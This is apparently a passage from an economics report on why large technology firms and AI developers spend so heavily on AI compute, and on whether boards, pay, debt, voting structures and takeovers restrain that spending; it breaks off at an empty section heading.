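Even the good outcome leaves a lot of risk. If another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 20%, the firm will keep developing as long as the chance of disaster is below about 20% a year, because it counts only its own lost profits.

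Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present a companion model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind considered. When the risk is high, restraint is the only one. In between, firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities. The middle case resembles the position of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too.

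### What a loyal board would approve

Suppose the board of one of the four firms in the contest caps the firm's spending at $75 billion. Each of the three rivals raises its spending from $150 billion to about $165 billion, so the industry's total falls only from $600 billion to about $569 billion. The capped firm's expected profit drops from $50 billion to about $31 billion, while each rival's rises to about $67 billion. A board that serves only its own shareholders would reject the cap. AI executives make a similar calculation when they warn that spending too little is more dangerous than spending too much.

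Better corporate governance therefore does not end a race. It can remove the spending that comes from empire building, and directors can ask whether managers have allowed for what rivals are building. But even when managers want exactly what their shareholders want, each firm still spends $150 billion. Governance could also speed the race up by aligning managers who prefer a quiet life with their shareholders. Such managers spend less than their shareholders would like, so the industry would waste less if all four firms had them.

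An investor who owns 1% of only the capped firm loses about $195 million from the cap, but an investor who owns 1% of all four firms gains about $315 million, because the firms together spend less competing for the same prize.

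## Whether these incentives drive spending on frontier AI

The largest American technology companies hardly changed their capital spending between 2022 and 2023, but by 2026 they expected to spend about five times as much. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, took these figures from company filings and managers' forecasts and made their own estimates for 2027.

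| Capital spending, $ billion | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

Amazon's figures include warehouses, and Microsoft's and Oracle's fiscal years end in June and May, respectively. The forecasts date from June 2026, and some are already out of date. Alphabet now expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

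A low cost of capital, mispricing, empire building, overconfidence and a spending race could each produce an increase like this. These explanations make different predictions about where the money comes from, when the spending starts and what managers believe about it.

### Spare cash at Alphabet and Meta

In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion, so its free cash flow in the accounting sense was minus $9.1 billion, compared with minus $5.9 billion the quarter before. Rijo (2026) also reports, in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter and bought back no shares. In June it had announced raising $84.8 billion from shareholders. Its long-term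 debt rose about 479% in a year, according to the Chinese report *Alphabet财报* (凤凰网, 2026).

Working capital, which covers items such as unpaid customer bills, inventories and taxes, also contributed to the shortfall. It absorbed $17.4 billion, after supplying $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that change, Alphabet would have had about $12 billion left over. Some of the change probably comes from AI too, since Alphabet now sells its own AI chips to customers as complete systems, and its inventories rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months.

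Meta's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the same quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Its free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion, from $784 million the quarter before and $10.6 billion a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta plans to pay for more of its AI work by moving money from its loss-making virtual reality business.

### Contracts that asset growth misses

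Alphabet's total assets rose from $595 billion at the end of 2025 to $1,003 billion nine months later, an increase of 69%. In Fu's ranking of US companies, the typical company in the second-fastest-growing tenth grew by 43% over a full year. But Alphabet's capital spending in those nine months was $132 billion, less than a third of the increase in its assets. Much of the rest was probably money from investors that it had not yet spent and changes in the value of its stakes in other companies.

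Asset growth also leaves out leases that have not started, because a company records the asset when it can start using the building, not when it signs the lease. If a company signs a $50 billion lease in 2026 for a data centre that opens in 2028, the lease adds nothing to its assets until 2028, when it adds the full $50 billion. A researcher looking for overinvestment in the balance sheet would see the lease two years after the managers made the decision.

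Microsoft's leases of this kind grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

A contract to buy cloud services may never produce an asset, because the customer records the cost as it uses the service. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. Yet the company's amended prospectus in November listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's assets have grown too, but largely because investors have given it cash.

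Estimates of the commitments vary with what people count. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion of future leases, based on the October version of the prospectus. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a higher total, and Tully counted $630 billion. Kahn put the total as high as $750 billion, including leases of computing chips.

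The contracts also differ in how firmly they commit Anthropic to paying. About 70% of Tully's $630 billion is payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice. For judging whether managers have overinvested, only the part they cannot cancel resembles a finished data centre. The rest is closer to an option that Anthropic can drop if demand disappoints.

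### OpenAI, Anthropic and their suppliers

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. Investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, invested another $122 billion in the company in early 2026.

In February OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A company presentation from July put the figure at about $856 billion, 43% higher, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The July figure also covers infrastructure, which may explain some of the difference. In the same presentation OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. It can plan to spend more while burning less because partners finance much of the building. The plan also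 relies on revenue growing about 77% a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

Anthropic often depends on the same outside companies for computing capacity and money. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to Inter Capital. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the November share sale. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and two other chip companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one. AMD had earlier agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

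Broadcom supplies equipment to Anthropic, offers it financing to help pay the rent, and owns some of its shares. It also guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion borrowed by a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to capefearadvisors.

A supplier can have good reason to fund a developer whose projects lose money. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in a developer, which spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. Even if the shares are worth only $5 billion, the chipmaker gains $1 billion. But if chips are scarce, the chipmaker could have sold them to someone else for $10 billion, so it would make the deal only if it thought the shares were worth at least that much. Supplier financing is therefore better evidence of a developer's prospects during a chip shortage than during a glut.

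### Low cost of capital

According to q-theory, companies might be building because investors have become willing to accept lower returns. Wachter and Wachter's model provides a way to check whether a fall in the cost of capital could be large enough. In the model, an AI sector with capital K and productivity z produces

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much extra capital adds to output. Companies add capital until the last dollar earns the cost of capital r plus δ, the share of the equipment's value that wears out each year. Leaving aside the chance of future jumps in productivity, which the full model includes, the best amount of capital is

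K = z × (α/(r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

K doubles if z doubles. Wachter and Wachter conclude that the planned investment makes sense if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7 times.

A fall in the cost of capital, r, could also raise K 2.7 times. If r starts at 10% and the depreciation rate, δ, is 15%, r would have to fall to about zero when α is one half, or to about minus 2% when α is one third. Most of the yearly cost of AI equipment comes from its rapid depreciation, so cheaper capital can explain only a small part of the increase.

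The cost of capital may even have risen. In Wachter and Wachter's model of the boom, the return on safe assets rises by about half a percentage point and the extra return investors require on shares rises by about three points, because the future becomes much less certain. These figures come from the model and are not measurements.

### Mispricing

If overpriced shares drove the spending, companies should have sold shares and invested the proceeds. The large companies did not do this at first. Alphabet's capital spending began to climb in 2024, two years before its big share sale, and it was still buying back its own shares in 2025. Overpricing could have raised spending without a share sale if managers spent heavily to please excited investors. That may have happened in 2024 and 2025, but Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 13% after its third-quarter results in 2026, so investors are not rewarding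 all spending now.

Mispricing matters more for OpenAI and Anthropic, which could not have promised to buy so much compute without investors' money. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that investors were "overexcited about AI", according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg acknowledges possible AI bubble, defends Meta's aggressive investments* (2025). OpenAI raised its $122 billion a few months later. This fits the mispricing explanation, in which executives sell shares when they think investors are too excited, although Altman may have meant investors in other companies.

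Before Anthropic's listing, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, about 40 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. That multiple is unusually high, but Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times its level a year earlier. In May 2026, Wang and Chen found signs of a bubble in highly valued private AI developers. They thought the prices of the largest listed infrastructure companies were much better supported, because those companies already had high revenue and wide profit margins.

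### Empire building

Jensen expected the most waste in companies with far more cash than good projects. The large technology companies had plenty of cash in 2023, but Amazon cut its capital spending by 17% that year and Meta by about 10%. From 2024 to 2026, planned capital spending grew by a factor of 2.4 at Amazon, 3.4 at Alphabet, 3.5 at Meta and 4 at Microsoft.

A shared cause, such as a new technology or the behaviour of rivals, explains better than spare cash why all four companies increased their spending at once. Their chief executives include Mark Zuckerberg, a founder who owns a large stake in Meta, and hired managers with much smaller stakes. If the main cause were a desire to run a bigger company, their spending should differ more. That desire could still have made the increase larger, since a promising technology helps managers justify expansion.

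Jensen's theory can still apply to Alphabet and Meta now that they spend more than they bring in, because he defined free cash flow as cash beyond what worthwhile projects need. Suppose a company's operations bring in $40 billion, it has $25 billion of worthwhile projects and it spends $50 billion. It has free cash flow of $15 billion by Jensen's definition, but overinvesting by $25 billion leaves it with free cash flow of minus $10 billion in its accounts.

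Companies that have lost their spare cash turn to outside investors for more money, and Jensen counted on those investors to examine a company's plans. However, a lender to Alphabet has little need to examine a data centre. Alphabet's operations brought in $127 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it could repay the loan even if the data centre failed. People who bought its new shares likewise bought a stake in Google Search as well as the data centres.

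Jensen's theory therefore applies better to financial slack, which includes unused borrowing capacity as well as cash. Alphabet and Meta still have a lot of slack, but it shrinks in every quarter that they spend more than they earn.

OpenAI has never had spare cash of its own. Anthropic raised about $117 billion after expenses in November and holds far more cash than it did a year ago. But it has also promised to pay about $452 billion before the end of 2030, so most of the money it raised is already committed. If its managers have overinvested, they did so when they signed those contracts.

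### Overconfidence and what executives have said

In July 2024 an analyst asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the industry might have too much capacity by 2025. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to the transcript of Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). He added that Alphabet could use any spare capacity elsewhere in its business.

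In September 2025 Zuckerberg told the *Access* podcast that an AI bubble was "quite possible". He said it would be very unfortunate if Meta ended up "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars", but he thought "the risk is higher on the other side" (Molla, *Zuckerberg*).

An executive can make this argument without being overconfident. Suppose a company loses L if it builds and demand is weak, and loses G if it holds back and demand is strong. With a probability p of strong demand, it should build if

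p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L/(L + G). If L is $200 billion and G is $1 trillion, building makes sense whenever the chance of strong demand is above 17%. If G is only $100 billion, the chance has to be above 67%. The argument depends on G, the cost of missing out, and outsiders have little means of checking an executive's estimate of it.

Pichai's point about spare capacity implies a smaller L, but it was more convincing in 2024, when Alphabet spent $53 billion, than it is now that Alphabet spends almost four times as much. A company can find other uses for a few extra buildings more easily than for a year's worth of short-lived AI servers.

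Malmendier and Tate expected overconfident chief executives to avoid selling new shares, so Alphabet's share sale is some evidence against overconfidence. The evidence is weak because an overconfident executive who thought that falling behind would be disastrous might sell shares even at a price that seemed too low.

OpenAI had aimed for $10 billion of revenue in 2025 and took in $13 billion, so its managers were too cautious about that year. But its compute plan depends on revenue in 2030, and beating a one-year target is weak evidence that a company can grow tenfold in four years. Wachter and Wachter note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that the industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Anthropic is more guarded in its prospectus, where, according to Kahn, it warns investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly"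 to meet its commitments, and that its growth rate will probably fall. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence of what managers believe.

### A spending race

In a spending race, we should expect managers to worry about their position relative to rivals. Pichai raised this concern in his 2024 answer, saying that "not investing to be at the front" had much more serious downsides than investing too much. Zuckerberg was willing to risk a couple of hundred billion dollars because Meta might otherwise be late to superintelligence, or AI smarter than people. If another company gets there first, Meta loses, but the industry as a whole does not.

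The companies' spending plans have also risen together, but good news about demand would also make plans rise together. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Pichai said the company would spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year to meet customer demand and pursue growing opportunities.

The companies' reluctance to wait is better evidence of a race. A company with no rivals would have good reason to delay when it was unsure of demand, because it could learn more about what customers wanted and buy better chips later. Waiting does much more harm if rivals will take the company's customers in the meantime. Building before demand is clear therefore suggests that managers fear being late. Data centres take years to build, so even a company without rivals would start early, but this applies less to servers than to buildings.

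Some of the companies' gains also come at each other's expense. Google Cloud has been taking market share from Amazon and Microsoft, according to 凤凰网. The market is growing quickly, so gains from rivals are only part of the return on Google's spending, but they lead companies to spend more than is best for the industry as a whole.

### The case that the spending is justified

Demand has so far kept up with much of the new capacity. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and 103% in the third, to $30.7 billion. Its profit margin widened to 36.2%, Gerut reports, whereas a glut would normally push prices and margins down. The analyst who asked Pichai about a possible glut was worried about 2025, and Google Cloud is growing faster more than a year later.

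A rough calculation suggests that the return could be adequate. Google Cloud's annualized revenue in the third quarter was about $62 billion higher than a year earlier. If the additional revenue earned the average margin, it would bring in about $23 billion a year in operating profit. Alphabet spent about $160 billion on property and equipment over the same four quarters, so the return would be about 14%.

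That figure could be too low, because some of the spending went to Search and other businesses, and some of the equipment was not yet in use. It could also be too high, because operating profit doesn't yet include the full cost of the new equipment. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the quarter, about a sixth of what it spent. If 65% of that spending went to servers and networking equipment that lasts six years, those purchases will add about $1.4 billion to depreciation in each of the next 24 quarters, and the next quarter's purchases will add more.

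Anthropic's figures have improved even faster. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to about $2.07 in the second quarter of 2026. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for development. Four-fifths of that spending was therefore a bet on future models. To pay the $452 billion it owes by the end of 2030, Anthropic will need about $106 billion a year, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue.

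Some of this demand comes from companies that suppliers have funded. Google Cloud's customers include AI developers such as Anthropic, which Google has funded. Anthropic's success still depends on its own customers, who mostly pay for what they use and are free to leave.

Wachter and Wachter estimate what companies must expect for their spending to make sense. Their 2.7-fold rise in productivity would by itself add about five percentage points to US economic growth between now and 2030. If more jumps of the same size follow, the total could reach 58 points, with AI making up 39% of the economy. They contrast this with economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7% in total over ten years. If Acemoglu is right, the companies are spending far too much.

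These results can't show that the spending is justified, because Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest only in projects that at least earn their cost of capital. Their model also treats the AI sector as a single investor. In a race, some of each company's return comes at its rivals' expense, so companies might spend this much even if they expected a much smaller rise in productivity.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that overpriced shares might leave the economy better off. In the model, AI investment shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. The extra savings can support a permanently larger stock of capital, but the economy won't reach it if share prices stay at their ordinary level. A period of excessive optimism raises share prices and encourages enough investment to start the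 process.

The outcome depends on when the optimism ends. If it ends before the stock of capital passes a threshold, the economy goes back to where it started. If it ends later, share prices fall but the capital remains and workers' wages are higher. Investors who bought at the top can lose money in both cases. For the capital to remain, companies would have to keep replacing worn-out AI servers, which they choose to do in the model once capital has passed the threshold. Caballero shows that this second outcome is possible, but not that the AI boom will last long enough to reach it.

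### Evidence from earlier investment booms

Early in the boom, the economist Owen Lamont warned in *Massive AI spending* (2025), written for the asset manager Acadian, that when companies plan to invest a lot, their shares have tended to earn low returns afterwards. This has held for individual companies and for the US stock market as a whole, and plans predicted the market's returns better than past spending did.

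Lamont cites research showing that during the boom around 1999 and 2000, finance chiefs planned heavy capital spending and profit forecasts were too optimistic. In 2009, during the financial crisis, planned spending and profit forecasts were both very low. Another study found that corporate investment peaks when investors are optimistic, and that disappointing profits and lower stock returns tend to follow. Listed telecoms service companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, just before the industry's crash.

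The AI boom is bigger than the telecoms boom was. The five companies in the table expect to spend almost five times as much in 2026 as in 2022, and their 2026 total is equivalent to about 2.4% of US output. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5%, according to Wachter and Wachter.

Lamont nevertheless called AI spending a "yellow flag" and not a red one, because companies were not selling many shares at the time. Lamont reasoned that managers who thought their companies' shares were overpriced would be selling them. Since then Alphabet has sold shares on a huge scale, Anthropic has gone public and OpenAI has raised $122 billion, so the warning is now stronger by Lamont's test.

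Lamont's warning is about stock returns, and he did not claim to know whether the money would be wasted. Shares can do badly after a boom because investors paid too much for good projects. The evidence for the whole market also comes from a small number of booms. Wang and Chen cite research finding that a crash becomes more likely after a sharp rise in an industry's share prices, but average returns are not necessarily lower. Lamont thought high capital spending was only a mildly bad sign on its own.

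### How well each explanation fits

The table grades each explanation by how much it contributes to the level of spending in late 2026, not by whether the spending will pay off.

| Explanation | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of capital | Weak: too small an effect on equipment that wears out quickly | Weak, for the same reason |
| Mispricing | Weak until 2025, moderate since Alphabet began selling shares | Moderate to strong: high share prices make the commitments possible |
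| Empire building | Weak to moderate: cash made fast growth easy but does not explain its timing | Weak: little spare cash before the commitments |
| Overconfidence | Moderate, but hard to distinguish from a reasonable bet | Moderate: plans depend on several more years of very fast growth |
| Spending race | Strong: executives fear being late more than overspending | Strong: a developer that falls behind has no older business to rely on |

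Growing demand also deserves a strong grade for both groups. It is compatible with the spending race, because a larger market gives companies more to compete for. For the large companies, the most likely explanation is that demand was real, rivalry made each of them build sooner and on a larger scale than it otherwise would have, and cash from their older businesses paid for most of it. OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors from the beginning, so a change in investors' mood would affect their spending much more.

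The overconfidence grades are the least certain, because an executive who is too optimistic and one who is rightly afraid of rivals will make the same decisions while demand is growing. They would behave differently if demand slowed. If a company kept ordering servers while its existing ones stood idle and its rivals cut back, neither demand nor competition would explain the spending.

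## Boards, shareholders and lenders as checks on spending

While demand for AI keeps growing, outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's executives are overinvesting, so the most useful checks are those that work regardless of the executives' motives. Investors use the term "capital discipline" for any arrangement that stops managers from funding projects that do not earn their cost of capital. Boards, shareholders and lenders can all impose it, but in 2026 they had little power over the companies spending the most on AI.

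### Required returns

Many boards approve a project only if its forecast return is above a minimum, known as a hurdle rate. The data centre from the earlier example costs $10 billion, brings in $2.5 billion a year for five years and returns just under 8%, so a board with a 10% hurdle rate would turn it down. But the forecasts come from the managers who want to build. If they raise the forecast receipts by 10%, the return rises to almost 12% and the board would approve the project.

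If the board raised the hurdle rate to 12%, it would also reject honest proposals that return 11%, and managers who knew the new rate could inflate their forecasts a little more. A better safeguard is to compare what earlier projects earned with what their sponsors promised, which catches both deliberate exaggeration and sincere overconfidence. But this takes time. Alphabet's servers generally last six years, and its yearly capital spending has grown about sixfold since 2023, so it spends most of the money before anyone knows what the first AI servers earned over their lives.

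Shareholders see little of how a board examines spending. Alphabet's board has five standing committees, none specifically for investment, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board created in October 2025, met once that year. The Executive Committee, made up of Pichai and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, did not meet. The full board may still have reviewed the building plans in detail.

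### Pay that charges for capital

A bonus based on profit can reward an executive for a bad project. If accountants spread the data centre's cost evenly over five years, the project adds $0.5 billion to profit every year. An executive who receives 1% of profit gains $5 million a year from a project that costs shareholders $523 million in present value.

The board can correct this by subtracting a charge for the capital still tied up in the project, here at 10% a year.

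| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts minus depreciation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capital tied up at the start of the year | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Charge for capital | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Profit after the charge | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Discounted at 10%, the bottom row adds up to minus $523 million, which is the project's net present value. An executive who shared in the losses as well as the gains would not build. But boards rarely make executives pay money back. If the bonus cannot fall below zero, the executive gets nothing for three years and $4 million in the last two, and building is attractive again.

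The accounting researcher James Wallace found in 1997 that companies that adopted pay plans with a capital charge then invested less, sold more assets and bought back more shares. These companies chose the plans themselves, so some had probably already decided to shrink.

Alphabet's four top executives below CEO Sundar Pichai each received $29 million to $42 million in 2025, mostly in stock units that they earn by staying at the company. This ties their pay to the share price, which can rise because of investors' enthusiasm for AI as well as good projects.

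Meta's board has decided that Mark Zuckerberg needs no cash pay or share awards because his existing stake aligns his interests with shareholders', according to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026). He owns about 13.4% of the company, so if Meta did misspend the "couple of hundred billion dollars" he has talked about, his share of a $200 billion loss would be about $27 billion. Few people would risk that much for the prestige of running a bigger company. It is more likely that he believes in the investment, and if he is wrong, a larger stake would not correct his mistake.

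### Dividends and buybacks

Jensen thought companies should pay out the cash they cannot invest well, so that managers who want to build have to ask investors for money. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025) credits this argument with changing how economists think about payouts, and notes that most of the stock market's value and earnings come from companies old enough to distribute their cash.

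Managers can stop returning cash to shareholders whenever they find another use for it, especially if they return it through share buybacks, which carry no promise of being repeated. Alphabet spent $69.6 billion on dividends and buybacks in 2024, equal to 56% of its operating cash flow. In 2025 it spent $55.7 billion, or 34%, while its capital spending rose by 74%. The dividend grew, but it made up only $10 billion of the 2025 total. Meta bought back $26.3 billion of shares in 2025 and then none for four quarters, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026).

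If the data centres are good projects, shareholders should be glad the companies kept the cash. But the companies stopped payouts just when shareholders might have wanted a say in how the cash was spent.

Buybacks have also strengthened Zuckerberg's control. Meta pays employees partly in new shares, which would gradually reduce his voting power, but it has bought back more shares than it has issued. His voting power rose from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in 2026.

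### Debt

A promise to repay debt is firmer than a promise to pay dividends because lenders can take a company to court if it misses a payment. In the same 1986 article, Jensen recommended that companies with too much cash borrow money and give it to shareholders, so that future cash would go to lenders. Borrowing to build, by contrast, gives managers more to spend at first.

The economist René Stulz examined the disadvantage of debt in a 1990 model. Suppose a company has $80 billion of good projects, and its managers invest whatever cash they have, which is $100 billion in a good year and $70 billion in a bad year.

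| $ billion | Good year, no debt | Good year, $20 billion due | Bad year, no debt | Bad year, $20 billion due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash left to invest | 100 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Spent on good projects | 80 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Spent on bad projects | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the good year, debt payments of $20 billion stop the managers from wasting $20 billion. In the bad year, the same payments force them to drop $20 billion of good projects, on top of the $10 billion they could not afford anyway. The managers cannot easily raise the missing money. Managers who like to invest always say they need more, so investors who cannot see the company's cash or projects have no reason to believe them this time.

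Suppose each dollar spent on bad projects loses 30 cents and each dollar spent on good ones gains 20 cents. The debt saves shareholders $6 billion in a good year and costs them $4 billion in a bad one. If the two are equally likely, shareholders gain $1 billion on average. If the chance of a bad year is 70%, they lose $1 billion on average. They break even when the chance is 60%.

In 1996 Larry Lang, Eli Ofek and Stulz found that companies with more debt later grew more slowly, but only if the stock market put a low value on their assets, a sign that investors saw few good opportunities. This suggests that debt can restrain companies with poor prospects without doing much harm to the others. The finding could also mean that managers who expected slow growth chose to borrow more.

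The harm that heavy debt does to an AI company in a bad year depends on what made the year bad. If demand for AI falls, Meta's cash and the value of its planned data centres fall together, so Meta loses little by cancelling some of them. But in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, a ruling Meta plans to appeal. A payment like that would reduce Meta's cash without making its data centres less useful, so heavy debt would force it to drop good projects.

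Meta and Alphabet have far less debt than that. At 5% interest, the $28.7 billion of notes Alphabet sold in the third quarter would cost it about $1.4 billion a year, less than 1% of the cash its operations produced in 2025.

Anthropic's $452 billion of payments due by the end of 2030 look more like the debt in Stulz's model, because the company must make them in good years and bad. But the payments are for computing power, so they commit managers in advance to data centres, whereas ordinary debt takes away money that managers might have spent on too many of them.

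### Supervoting shares

Shareholders elect the directors, who can replace the chief executive. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders control that vote through supervoting shares, which carry ten votes each. Alphabet also has ordinary shares with one vote and a third class with none. Its supervoting shares make up 6.9% of all shares but carry 58.9% of the votes. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.7% of the votes.

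In 2026, shareholders at Alphabet and Meta proposed moving to one vote per share. The table gives the counts for these and some related votes, from the analysis of Alphabet's meeting and Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The last column shows estimated results without the insiders' votes. The Meta estimates come from *Meta AGM Results*, by the blogger corpgov.

| Proposal | For (billion votes) | Against (billion votes) | Support | Estimated support without insiders |
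|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 3.85 | 8.50 | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 1.31 | 3.65 | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Alphabet: approve executive pay | 9.99 | 2.33 | 80.8% | 40.7% |
| Meta: vote on executive pay every year | 1.35 | 3.62 | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Meta: publish votes by share class | 1.00 | 3.96 | 20.1% | 64.7% |

The estimates assume that insiders always voted as the board recommended. The Alphabet figures exclude all supervoting shares, while the Meta figures exclude only Zuckerberg's votes. Investors can only estimate because neither company publishes voting results by share class, which is why the pension investor Railpen backed the proposal that Meta publish them.

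Repeating the vote has made little difference. The Alphabet proposal received about 31% support in 2023, according to Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), and about 31% again in 2025 and 2026. Its supporters estimated that 98% of outside votes were in favour in 2025, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The Meta proposal, as quoted in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, would have given the board seven years to phase out the extra votes.

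Shareholders made 20 proposals at the two meetings, and none was for the company to spend less on AI. Several were about AI, including its water use, misinformation and its training data. Outside shareholders clearly want more power, but these votes don't show whether they would use it to cancel data centres.

Amazon and Microsoft have no supervoting shares, while the founders of Meta and Alphabet hold them. Yet Microsoft's capital spending is forecast to grow fourfold from 2024 to 2026, more than Meta's or Alphabet's. Amazon's is forecast to grow the least of the four. Four companies are too few to be sure, but founder control does not seem to be the main reason for the boom in spending.

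### Meta's non-voting shares

Even a founder with supervoting shares would eventually lose control by spending far more than the business earned, because selling ordinary voting shares to raise money reduced the founder's share of the votes. In October 2026, Meta announced a class of nonvoting shares, which it can sell without reducing Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes.

Meta was far from the old limit. The shares that approved the plan had about 3.16 billion votes, or 56.1% of the total, so there are about 5.6 billion votes. Zuckerberg has 60.6% of them and would keep his majority until Meta had issued about 1.2 billion more one-vote shares. Gerut estimates that Meta could have raised about $700 billion before reaching the limit, or roughly five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate.

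Directors resisted some of what Zuckerberg wanted. Gerut reports that the three directors on the committee negotiating the plan at one point discussed resigning. They called his request for 20 new shares for every existing one, plus a pay package, "excessive" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). The agreed plan starts with one new share for each existing share. Zuckerberg may sell a fifth of his new shares freely, but to sell any of the rest he must give up an equal number of supervoting shares.

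Other shareholders had no say, because companies through which Zuckerberg holds his shares approved the plan in writing and Meta held no meeting. Two union funds and two individual investors sued in Delaware on 27 October. They allege that he "bullied" the committee and threatened to block any sale of new voting shares to fund Meta's plans. If so, his wish to keep control could have restrained Meta's spending, and the non-voting shares would remove that restraint.

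A lawsuit is also a poor way to challenge the spending itself. Delaware courts closely examine deals in which a controlling shareholder has a personal interest, as Zuckerberg does here, but they generally leave ordinary business decisions, such as how many data centres to build, to the board.

### Takeovers and activists

A hostile buyer can profit from overinvestment by acquiring the company and cancelling the bad projects, but only if the savings exceed the premium it pays. At a value of $1.5 trillion, a 20% premium for Meta would come to $300 billion. If a quarter of Meta's roughly $140 billion of yearly capital spending were waste and the buyer could stop it for ten years, the savings would be worth only about $215 billion at a 10% cost of capital. Even if Zuckerberg did not hold a majority of the votes, Meta could therefore waste a great deal before a takeover became profitable.

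Activist investors spend less than an acquirer would because they buy only a small stake and campaign for other shareholders' votes. Research on free cash flow found less overinvestment where activists were present or shareholders threatened to intervene. Activists are therefore a realistic check on spending at Amazon and Microsoft. At Alphabet and Meta, they can embarrass the founders but cannot outvote them.

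### Falling share prices

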